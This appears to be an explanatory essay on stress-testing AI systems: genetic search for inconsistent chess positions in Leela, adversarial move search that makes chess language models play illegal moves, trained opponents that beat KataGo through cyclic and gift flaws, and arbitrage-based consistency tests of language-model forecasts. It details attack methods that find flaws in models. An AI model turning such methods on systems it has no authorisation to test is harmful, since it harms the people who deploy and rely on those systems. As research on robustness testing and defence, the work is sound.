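A chess player who read the study objected that a limit of 400 or even 1,600 nodes severely handicaps Leela. He argued that its reputation comes from tournaments where it searches far more nodes, and that at these settings it might play only like a strong amateur or a grandmaster. He ran one of the mirrored positions on his own computer, and Leela found the winning rook move in both versions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

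The team replied that one set of test games had put a 2021 version of Leela at a rating of roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. The highest human rating ever is 2,882. After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the critic agreed that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes or more, though probably not with only one node.

The first row of the table above describes a very strong human-level player, and the other two describe superhuman ones. The violation rate fell mostly between the first row and the second. The critic's experiment shows that a little more search can repair a particular violation, but it can't show that the same extra search repairs all of them. At 3,200 nodes, the team was still finding new examples without using any clever method to look for them.

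### Stockfish: better judgement or more search?

Stockfish, the other engine, uses a faster, more traditional search that examines far more positions and evaluates each one with a quick function. Version 15.1 offered two such functions, a small neural network and an older, less accurate formula written by human experts.

The team adjusted each version's node count until it scored about 50% against Leela at 400 nodes in a match of at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed 81,000 nodes and the handwritten one 4.1 million. They also ran the handwritten version at 81,000 nodes, where it would lose most games to the neural version. The table gives the share of positions with a difference above 0.25.

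| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Mirrored position | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

These rates are much higher than Leela's, but the two engines use different scales. Stockfish rates a win as certain when it is only very likely, which inflates the differences.

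Comparisons within the table are safer. Between the two versions of equal strength (the first and last columns), the one with the weaker evaluation function was more consistent on all four checks. At equal nodes, the neural version plays much better chess, but it had slightly more violations on recommended moves and mirrored positions, and clearly fewer on forced moves and rotated boards. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. The evidence does seem slight, since the neural version did better on two of the four checks at equal nodes. But an engine can evidently become much stronger without becoming more consistent on every rule.

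Search also reduced violations less here than in Leela. Searching fifty times more nodes cut the handwritten version's violations above 0.25 by a factor of about 3 on three checks and 10 on the fourth. Leela's trend would predict factors of 8 to 35. More severe violations, those above 0.75, fell further, by factors of 7 to 18.

### Breeding positions that cause violations

All the results so far come from positions chosen without regard to Leela's answers. For rotated boards, the team also tried a directed search, using a genetic algorithm, a method that improves a set of candidates by selection and random variation. It needs only Leela's evaluations and no access to the network's internals. It works as follows:

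1. Generate a population of 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Give each position a fitness score, equal to the difference between Leela's evaluation of the board and its evaluation of the same board turned by 180 degrees.
3. Select parents by tournament: draw a group of positions from the population, keep those with the highest fitness, and repeat.
4. Pair the parents at random and exchange some pieces between the two boards (crossover).
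5. Make a small random change to each new board (mutation).
6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, then start again with a fresh random population.

The team stopped the search after 50,000 positions and compared the result with 50,000 random positions. Leela ran at 1,600 nodes, and the team ran the whole search twice to see how much the outcome varied.

Random sampling found severe violations, with a difference above 0.75, in 0.01% of positions, or about five boards. With the same number of positions, the two genetic searches found them in 0.08% and 0.2%, or about 40 and 100 boards. The second search also found a difference above 1, larger than any in the random sample.

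The genetic search found fewer small violations than random sampling did. One likely reason is that the search tested only the half-turn, while the random sampling of rotated boards took the largest difference over all seven symmetries. If so, the comparison also understates the search's advantage on severe violations.

An early online summary put the genetic search's advantage over random sampling at 40 times, while the final paper says up to nine. The summary compared 0.4% of positions with 0.01%. The final paper still gives 0.01% for random sampling but a lower share for the genetic search. Neither multiple deserves much weight, because both divide by only about five positions from random sampling. If there had been three instead of five, the same 40 positions from the genetic search would give a ratio of 13, and if there had been seven, a ratio of 6. The rounded figures for the better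 of the two final searches suggest a ratio of about 20.

The number of violations also overstates how many separate flaws the search found. A population of 1,000 bred for 20 generations uses about 20,000 positions, so unless the runs stopped early, 50,000 positions allow only two full runs and part of a third. Boards within a run descend from one another and share pieces and squares, so a hundred violations could be variations on a few patterns. A developer who wants to know how many flaws to fix would need to group similar boards first.

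The biggest gap in the experiment is that the team ran the genetic search at only one strength, 400 nodes, but measured the violation rate on random positions from 1 to 3,200 nodes. If a search at 3,200 nodes found violations as easily as one at 400, its advantage over random sampling would grow as Leela improved. If violations became harder to find at the same pace with both methods, the advantage would stay the same, and adding nodes would protect against an attacker as well as it protects ordinary users. The data are consistent with either possibility. The same paper's experiment with legal cases, where a chosen change of wording flipped far more verdicts than a random one, has the same limitation.

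### Chess models that break the rules

A newer study, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), does compare ordinary play with directed search across models of different quality. Balogh and Jelasity trained small language models only on lists of chess moves. Each model predicts the next move from the moves so far, and the test is whether that move is legal. This is simpler than a consistency check because a single illegal move is wrong by itself, but it allows the same comparison.

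The experiment used 24 models of 86 million parameters each, trained on six collections of games: three of random legal games and three of games played by people or engines. Half the models learned to predict the move played, as language models usually do. The other half learned to give equal probability to every legal move, which teaches the rules more directly. Some models in each half were also trained to report where the pieces stood, but this made little difference.

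To attack a model, the search plays White and the model plays Black, after an opening of ten moves from the model's own training games. White must always play legally. For each legal move a available after the game so far, s, White looks up the probability M that the model would assign to every illegal reply b, and picks the move that makes the most likely illegal reply as likely as possible:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

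White wins if the model plays an illegal move or wrongly announces that the game is over. A variant of the search adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking the largest. The table compares this variant with an opponent that plays random legal moves. Each figure in the last two columns comes from 1,000 games.

| Training games | Model learned to predict | Illegal moves in ordinary games | Games broken by random play | Games broken by search |
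|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | Move played | 3.66% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | Move played | 0.86% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | Move played | 0.14% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | Move played | 3.60% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | Move played | 0.23% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million by people | Move played | 0.15% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| 500,000 random | All legal moves | 4.61% | 97.5% | 100% |
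| 2 million random | All legal moves | 1.38% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | All legal moves | 0.15% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | All legal moves | 3.29% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | All legal moves | 0.09% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million by people | All legal moves | 0.02% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

The top three rows show the contrast most clearly. Training on twenty times more games cut the rate of illegal moves in ordinary games 26-fold, to 0.14% per move, but the search still produced an illegal move in 99.4% of games. The search results are per game rather than per move, but that doesn't explain the gap. Black makes about 48 moves in an average random game, so at 0.14% per move we would expect an illegal move in only 6 or 7% of games.

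More training made the models more robust to the search, but this gain was small compared with the fall in their error rate. With the original version of the search, the average game lasted 21 moves after the opening against the model trained on 500,000 random games, 28 against the next model and 52 against the one trained on 10 million. The average game against the last model was therefore about 2.5 times as long as against the first, while the error rate fell 26-fold.

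The kind of failure changed as well. The original search forced an illegal move in 84% of games against the model trained on 500,000 random games, but in only 45% against the model trained on 10 million. In another 50% of games, the second model wrongly announced the end of the game. Counting only illegal moves, the attacker's success fell by almost half, but the 45% is probably too low because a game stops at its first error, and some of the games that ended with a false announcement would have produced an illegal move later.

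Models trained to predict the moves of people or of Stockfish were much more robust, and the search broke only 48% of games against the best of them. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models were steering games towards familiar positions, so they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. With the original openings, the search had broken about 39% of games against the model trained on 16 million human games. It broke 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60. Much of the apparent robustness therefore depended on the starting position.

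That model also failed often without an attacker. When it played both sides, 43% of games contained an error, slightly above the original search's success rate from the same familiar openings. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because in self-play an error by either side counts. Still, a directed search doesn't always find errors much more often than letting a model run on its own.

The model in the bottom row of the table had the lowest rate of illegal moves in ordinary test games, about one in 5,000, yet it made an illegal move in 91% of its games against a random opponent. The difference comes from game length. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting both players, and many of the models start to fail soon after a game passes that point. Against a random opponent, this model lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening. Its ordinary test games were rarely long enough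 to reveal the problem. A tester could find it without a clever search by including long games in the test distribution.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and none is a superhuman player like Leela. But the pattern isn't limited to one design. The researchers trained another 24 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and those broke the rules even more readily.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of search. Besides the successful method, the researchers tried two others that also use the model's predictions or internal state. One picks the move that the model rates least likely. The other picks the move that most confuses a small program trained to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal state. Against the model trained to predict moves from 10 million random games, these methods broke 52% and 54% of games, compared with 67% for random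 moves and 97% for the successful search. A tester who had tried only the two weaker methods might have concluded that the model was more robust under attack than in random play.

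## Go engines: rare failures found by search and by trained opponents

Fluri and colleagues ran their genetic search at only one engine strength, so the chess experiments don't show whether stronger engines also resist a directed search better. Studies of Go partly answer this question. In one, researchers searched for small changes to the board that make an engine misjudge it, and repeated the search with the engine at five strengths. In others, researchers trained an opponent to beat one engine, then let that engine examine up to ten million positions before each move.

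Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Most of these experiments use KataGo, the strongest Go engine whose code is public. Like Leela in chess, KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The positions it examines before each move are called visits and correspond to Leela's nodes.

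### Stones that should make no difference

A stone placed deep inside territory that one player already controls usually changes neither the best move nor each player's chance of winning. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this as a consistency check, adding one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games and looking for cases where the engine's answer becomes badly wrong.

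The team used KataGo itself, at 800 visits, to decide which stones were meaningless. They accepted a stone if it lay inside one player's territory and adding it, with the same player still to move, changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. They tried single stones first and, if that failed, one stone of each colour.

An examiner of this kind may misjudge the same positions as the engine under test. The team therefore also had it evaluate the altered board after the move that had been best on the original board, and used whichever of the two estimates was better for the player to move.

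They searched for two kinds of failure, wrong estimates and losing moves. An estimate counts as wrong if the tested engine is within 15 points of the examiner's estimate on the original board but at least 50 points off on the altered one. A losing move is one the engine picks on the altered board that loses at least 50 points, although its original choice would still be good.

An average game allows about 600,000 altered boards, so running the examiner on all of them would take far too long. Instead, the team worked backwards from the final position and stopped checking a stone once it turned out to matter. A stone that would affect the result late in a game would usually have affected it earlier too, when less of the board was settled.

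The second shortcut is a simple inequality. Write v for the tested engine's estimate, V for the examiner's, s for the original board and s′ for the altered one. In a failure of the first kind, v(s′) and V(s′) differ by at least 0.5, while V(s) and V(s′) differ by at most 0.1. Therefore:

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The left-hand side can be calculated without running the slow examiner on the altered board. A board can't be a failure if its left-hand side is below 0.4, and this ruled out more than 99% of boards. The search was usually over a hundred times faster than fully checking every board.

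### The effect of more visits

The team varied KataGo's visits on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, an earlier engine from DeepMind. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one failure using up to two stones, and the average number of boards on which they ran KataGo.

| Visits | Games with a wrong estimate | Boards tried | Games with a losing move | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
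| 1 | 100% | 1,016 | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 95% | 4,454 | 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 95% | 6,501 | 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 89% | 18,516 | 100% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 58% | 76,426 | 68% | 89,512 |

The paper's abstract reports a losing move at 50 visits in 58% of games, but in the detailed results, 58% (11 of 19 games) is the share with wrong estimates, and 68% (13 of 19) is the share with losing moves.

More visits made wrong estimates much rarer among the boards tried. If the averages cover all 19 games, the search found one wrong estimate per 1,016 boards at one visit and about one per 132,000 at 50 visits, a 130-fold fall. But the share of games with at least one wrong estimate fell only from 100% to 58%, because the search can try so many boards in each game. The per-board figures aren't true violation rates, since the search follows a fixed order and stops at its first success, but the gap between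 the two declines is too large for the search method alone to explain.

A little search made losing moves more common. At 5 visits, the team needed fewer than a fifth as many boards to find one as at one visit. The network's suggestions steer the search, so with only a few visits KataGo may never consider the right move if the network rates it low.

The experiment stops at 50 visits. Lan and colleagues point out that the best Go engines are already superhuman with that little search, but matches often allow much more. The design also makes it hard to find failures in a stronger engine, because a failure counts only if the engine disagrees with KataGo at 800 visits. A mistake that KataGo still makes at 800 visits is not counted unless the hint reveals it.

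A comparison between two engines gave mixed results. KataGo wins more than 99% of games against Leela Zero, a Go engine related to the chess engine Leela, when both use 800 visits. When both used only their networks, KataGo was about seven times harder to push into a losing move (128,000 boards against 17,000) but about six times easier to push into a wrong estimate (6,200 against 37,500).

Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 failures. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after discussion. When KataGo or another engine had used its network alone, the players could see that every losing move was a mistake. When the engine had also searched, they could confirm only 70% of the losing moves as mistakes, so some failures at higher visit counts are subtler than the headline result suggests.

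### An objection about move history

Go networks take the last few moves as input, along with the board position. After Lan and colleagues add two stones, the move history implies that KataGo has just wasted a move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that this is unrealistic, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

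Lan and colleagues found that many failures came from the network relying too heavily on the most recent move. When they averaged its suggestions over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate for losing moves fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

The objection is right about games, since no opponent can force KataGo to waste a move, but the check is still valid. The best move in Go depends only on the board and whose turn it is, apart from rare cases involving the rules against repeating a position, and people who use KataGo for analysis can enter any position. These violations occur on permitted inputs, but ordinary play is unlikely to reach them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a game into one.

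### Training an opponent against a frozen engine

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. Like any other player, it can only place stones or pass. It starts with a random network and plays against a copy of KataGo that doesn't learn from the games. The opponent trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

To look ahead, the opponent has to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary engine uses its own network for both sides, but this opponent used KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn, so it could plan around the moves KataGo tends to play. This requires running KataGo on any position, but not reading the numbers inside its network.

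An opponent that starts as a random network loses every game against a superhuman engine, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore trained the opponent against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. It first faced an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through KataGo's training, playing without search. Whenever the opponent's win rate passed a set level, it moved on to a later checkpoint, until it reached the strongest network of 2022. The team then raised that network's visits in steps, up to 131,072.

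The first opponent they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Lan and colleagues replied that KataGo would have won these games under the scoring that people normally use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new opponent against the patched engine, and it exploited a more serious flaw.

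### The cyclic flaw

Sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show how the new opponent wins. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving fewer and fewer empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. The opponent then fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes the whole ring from the board, which usually decides the game.

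These are the opponent's results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the patch against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, with 95% ranges of roughly 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the difference between them could be chance. But the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance, and Wang and colleagues accept that search improves robustness.

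KataGo's losses fell by only about a quarter when search increased from 4,096 visits to ten million. If they had fallen the way Leela's violations did on random chess positions, they would have dropped by a factor of at least 60. The comparison is loose because it extends the chess trend far beyond its measured range and applies it to Go. A Go opponent also has a whole game to set up one failure.

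Training the opponent took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computation on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. That is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and far too little to produce a better Go player by the same methods.

The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats an engine that beats professionals. Letting it search more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have hurt. Both facts suggest that it wins by exploiting a specific flaw in the engine.

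People can exploit the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, studied the trained opponent's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat almost anyone.

Other engines misjudge the same positions. Without retraining, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. These rates are low, but the opponent loses to amateurs, so it should win essentially no games against either engine. It chose its moves as if it were still playing KataGo, so an opponent trained against either engine would probably do much better.

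### What a lost game has to do with consistency

An engine that rates its chances of winning at 60% and then loses hasn't contradicted itself, so losing a game isn't a failed consistency check. An engine can also contradict itself and still win, as the chess engines usually would after a violation.

When KataGo loses, its estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the opponent captures the ring.

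Two consistency rules apply to that collapse. The first is the recommended-move check from chess, under which KataGo's estimate should stay the same when it plays the move it considers best. The second is that its estimate before the opponent moves should not be higher than its estimate after any legal reply, because the opponent can choose that reply. If the estimate falls from 99% to almost zero, at least one step on the way must break one of these rules. If the whole fall happens in a single move, the severity is close to the largest possible.

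The second rule holds strictly only under perfect play. An estimated chance of winning allows for mistakes by both sides, so it can drop modestly after an unexpectedly good reply without contradiction. It is much harder to explain a drop from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat this way, especially when it happens in game after game.

Wang and colleagues recorded who won and how the estimates changed, but they didn't run these checks. Their 97% is therefore the success rate of one attack method after a certain amount of training, not a violation rate. It is a minimum for how vulnerable KataGo is to a hostile player, since a better attacker might win more often or against even more search.

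### The same engine in ordinary games

In average play, however, the 2022 network was about as strong as a top-100 European player even without search, and KataGo with a few thousand visits was far stronger than any human.

KataGo's forecasts of who will win are also good in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues measured them with the logarithmic loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the engine gave to the actual result. A 99% forecast has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. The average loss was low when KataGo played itself. In games that the trained opponent won, it was far higher for most of the game and fell close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

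Years of public use didn't reveal the flaw either. KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their work. That use is a very large sample of ordinary Go, which rarely produces the rings that trigger the flaw.

### Flaws that move during training

The series of increasingly strong victims also let the team test attacks on different checkpoints. An opponent that beat the final 2022 network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against a much earlier one. A version of the opponent that had learned to beat this very early checkpoint did badly against both later ones.

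Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have different vulnerabilities. If so, positions that an old version got wrong are a poor test of a new one, because training may have fixed those particular mistakes while others have appeared or remained.

The attacks may instead fail because an early checkpoint plays differently and never builds the ring, even if it would misjudge one. To win, the opponent has to both lead KataGo into building a ring and exploit its misjudgment there. The experiment compares win rates, so it shows that the attacks stopped working but can't fully separate these two explanations. Starting every checkpoint from the same ring positions would help separate them.

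### Later versions of KataGo

Once the flaw was public, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to remove it through further training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from cyclic positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the newer networks, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The table shows how each version did against opponents trained to beat it.

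| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The 27% and 56% figures at 65,536 visits come from different opponents, each with its own training, so they depend as much on the attacker as on KataGo. The rise therefore doesn't mean that KataGo became less robust between December and May. The 56% figure does show that a trained opponent could still beat a much-improved KataGo more than half the time, even when KataGo searched far beyond the roughly 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues estimate it needs to be superhuman.

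KataGo also became harder to attack. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate than against the network without this training, and they think much more of the training might make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the range of successful attacks has narrowed. After they tried a more intensive defence of nine rounds of attack and retraining, a new opponent still won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

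The gift attack exploits a separate flaw. The opponent sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this, and a group of the opponent's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. Training the opponent to do this took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against rings, probably because the mistake plays out in only two or three moves.

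Tseng and colleagues found this flaw by starting from an early version of the first cyclic opponent, before its play had settled on rings. Once an opponent can win by exploiting one flaw, training does little to push it toward a second, so we can infer very little from a successful attack about how many flaws there are.

### Are convolutional networks to blame?

All the engines known to have the cyclic flaw probably used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. A ring can stretch across much of the board, and Wu suggested that the networks had learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings.

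To test this, Tseng and colleagues built an engine around a vision transformer, a network in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. They trained it from scratch on games against itself. According to an estimate on the project website, the engine was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

An opponent trained against this engine won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings of stones. The original opponent, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of games against this engine at 512 visits. Convolutional networks therefore can't be the only cause of the flaw, though Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid it.

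The type of network may still affect how often an engine loses to a given attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a small convolutional network with one of the same depth that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic opponent, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

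The mixed network was also the better player, so greater strength and greater robustness went together in this case. But neither network faced an opponent trained against it, which matters because the May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original opponent every time and still lost almost half its games to a retrained one.

### The self-play explanation and its limits

Because the type of network is unlikely to be the main cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play, the method by which all these engines learned. An engine that plays only itself encounters only the positions it tends to create. If neither side builds rings or attacks them, the network trains on few examples of them, and its errors in judging them go uncorrected.

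Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training is finite, so the network has to extrapolate to positions that were rare in its training games.

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, KataGo's developer describes how such a guess goes wrong. An eye is an empty point enclosed by one player's stones, and a group with two eyes is normally safe because the enemy can't fill both. Some eyes are false, because the enemy can cut off and capture some of the stones around them. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the enemy holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, stones that look cut off may still connect the long way round, so an eye that is false by this rule can be real. A network that has learned such shortcuts from ordinary groups will apply them to rings and get the wrong answer.

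This account fits the evidence well, but nobody has tested it directly. All the strong engines in these studies learned from self-play, so comparing them can't show what a different training method would have done. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would test the explanation more fairly and might also remedy the failures.

The result from Ju and colleagues also suggests that self-play may not be the only cause. Their convolutional network learned from human games, without self-play, and still misjudged rings badly. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the underlying problem may be a shortage of examples from any source, with self-play as one common way to produce it. The evidence is weak, because the network was small and may have been too poor a player to rescue difficult positions.

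KataGo has now trained on a great many cyclic positions and still loses to new variations, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Wu points out that these positions vary in the size of the ring, the number of empty points around it, the eyes of each group and the number of groups fighting, which together produce an enormous number of cases. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination. Researchers don't know why it generalises so poorly here.

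The gift attack may have a slightly different origin. The network's training included many similar shapes from ordinary games, where giving up the two stones is usually harmless, but almost none in the circumstances that make the shape dangerous. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions don't change when he changes the rule about repetition, even though the rule decides the result.

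### Networks from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against newly trained opponents. The most recent network with a published result dates from May 2024, and KataGo has improved since then. KataGo's training website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. In the summer of 2026, the project released transformer networks, which the analysis service AI Sensei adopted because they misread complicated fights less often. Neither source reports how the new networks handle rings.

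The best available evidence is Wu's interview, in which he says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the "vast majority" of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that the problem is "still unsolved" and rare combinations still cause errors. The interview may predate the newest networks. His description is consistent with a large fall in the violation rate on known cyclic positions and with remaining failures that a directed search could find, but it isn't a measurement of either.

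The release of the transformer networks makes a new test especially worthwhile. The vision transformer that lost 78% of its games was weaker than KataGo and had far less training, so its result may not apply to the new networks.

KataGo's published ratings can't show whether stronger networks still have the cyclic flaw. They come from about two million games between different KataGo networks, which measure ordinary playing strength well. But none of those networks was trained to exploit the others, so a network could rise in the rankings and still have the flaw.

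## Language models tested with chosen questions instead of random ones

KataGo's trained opponents adapted to one engine over a long training run. Researchers looking for contradictions in language models rarely adapt their tests to one model so extensively. Most who choose their questions write difficult ones in advance and give every model the same set. Some ask the same question in several wordings and keep the worst result. Only a few run a directed search for contradictions.

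### Every bet on a fixed set of questions

Andrews and Sarkar ask a model about related events, then calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from its answers. By de Finetti's 1937 theorem, such a profit exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the answers. To prove this, one treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and lets a bettor buy or sell tickets at those prices.

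In the simple half of the proof, some distribution fits the prices, so every ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make money in every outcome. The other half treats the model's answers as a point in a space with one axis per event. The points that fit some distribution form a solid shape with flat faces. If the model's point lies outside this shape, a plane separates it from the shape, and the tilt of the plane gives the amounts to bet for a profit in every outcome.

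To find the best bets, let pᵢ be the price of event i and bᵢ the number of tickets that the bettor buys, with a negative number for a sale. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is the smallest profit over all outcomes, and the bettor makes it as large as possible:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve exactly. If the result is zero, no bet on these events can exploit the answers.

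In the published example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's scaled return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two smaller ranges add up to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the probability for the full range. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each smaller range and sells a third of a ticket on the full range. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one smaller range and pays out a third on the full range. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, 0.0334 / 3 ≈ 0.0111.

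The profit is also a lower bound on the error in the model's least accurate answer. It equals the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to change for all of them to become consistent. In the example, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount is enough. The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one of the model's answers must be off by at least 1.1 percentage points.

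These profits aren't comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues, because their bettor trades under a different rule. Under Andrews and Sarkar's rule, a model loses 0.05 whether it gives an event and its opposite 50% and 60% or 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues rate the second pair nearly six times worse than the first.

The linear program searches all bets on a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't search for new questions. Adding a question can raise the measured profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. The measured profit against a model may therefore be zero on 14 events and positive once a 15th is added.

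A tester can't add every question either, because the number of outcomes grows too fast. With four ranges for each day's return, four days have 256 outcomes and twenty days have about a trillion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full consistency is NP-complete in general, and limits the bettor to small groups of claims, such as a claim and its negation.

### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

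Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. Four basic ranges combine to form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

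The most consistent of the 15 models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.0021. Its profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least consistent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. On an average stock-day, at least one of the Mistral model's 14 answers was off by about 20 percentage points or more.

The models' accuracy, by contrast, was nearly equal, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Much of this contrast comes from differences between the two measures. Nobody can predict the next day's return well. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would score about 0.205. The Brier score also squares each error and averages over all the answers, so an error of 20 percentage points on one event in 14 adds only about 0.003. A model can therefore contradict itself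 badly with little effect on its measured accuracy, which is a good reason to measure consistency separately.

The strongest models in the test were not the most consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more consistent than newer and generally stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference.

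The choice of events also affected the average profit. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were connected. A closely connected set includes every part of some larger event. For example, four of its questions might ask about one stock falling sharply while another lands in each of its four ranges. Such sets raised the average profit by 0.001 when they involved two stocks, and by 0.002 when they involved one stock on two days. Both increases are small, but the larger is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's entire average on the simpler questions.

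### Remarks that should make no difference

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short remark from an imaginary user to every question they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the seven remarks they tried raised the profit significantly, even those saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from the gut feeling of 70% mentioned earlier and the remark "I'm feeling really optimistic about this."

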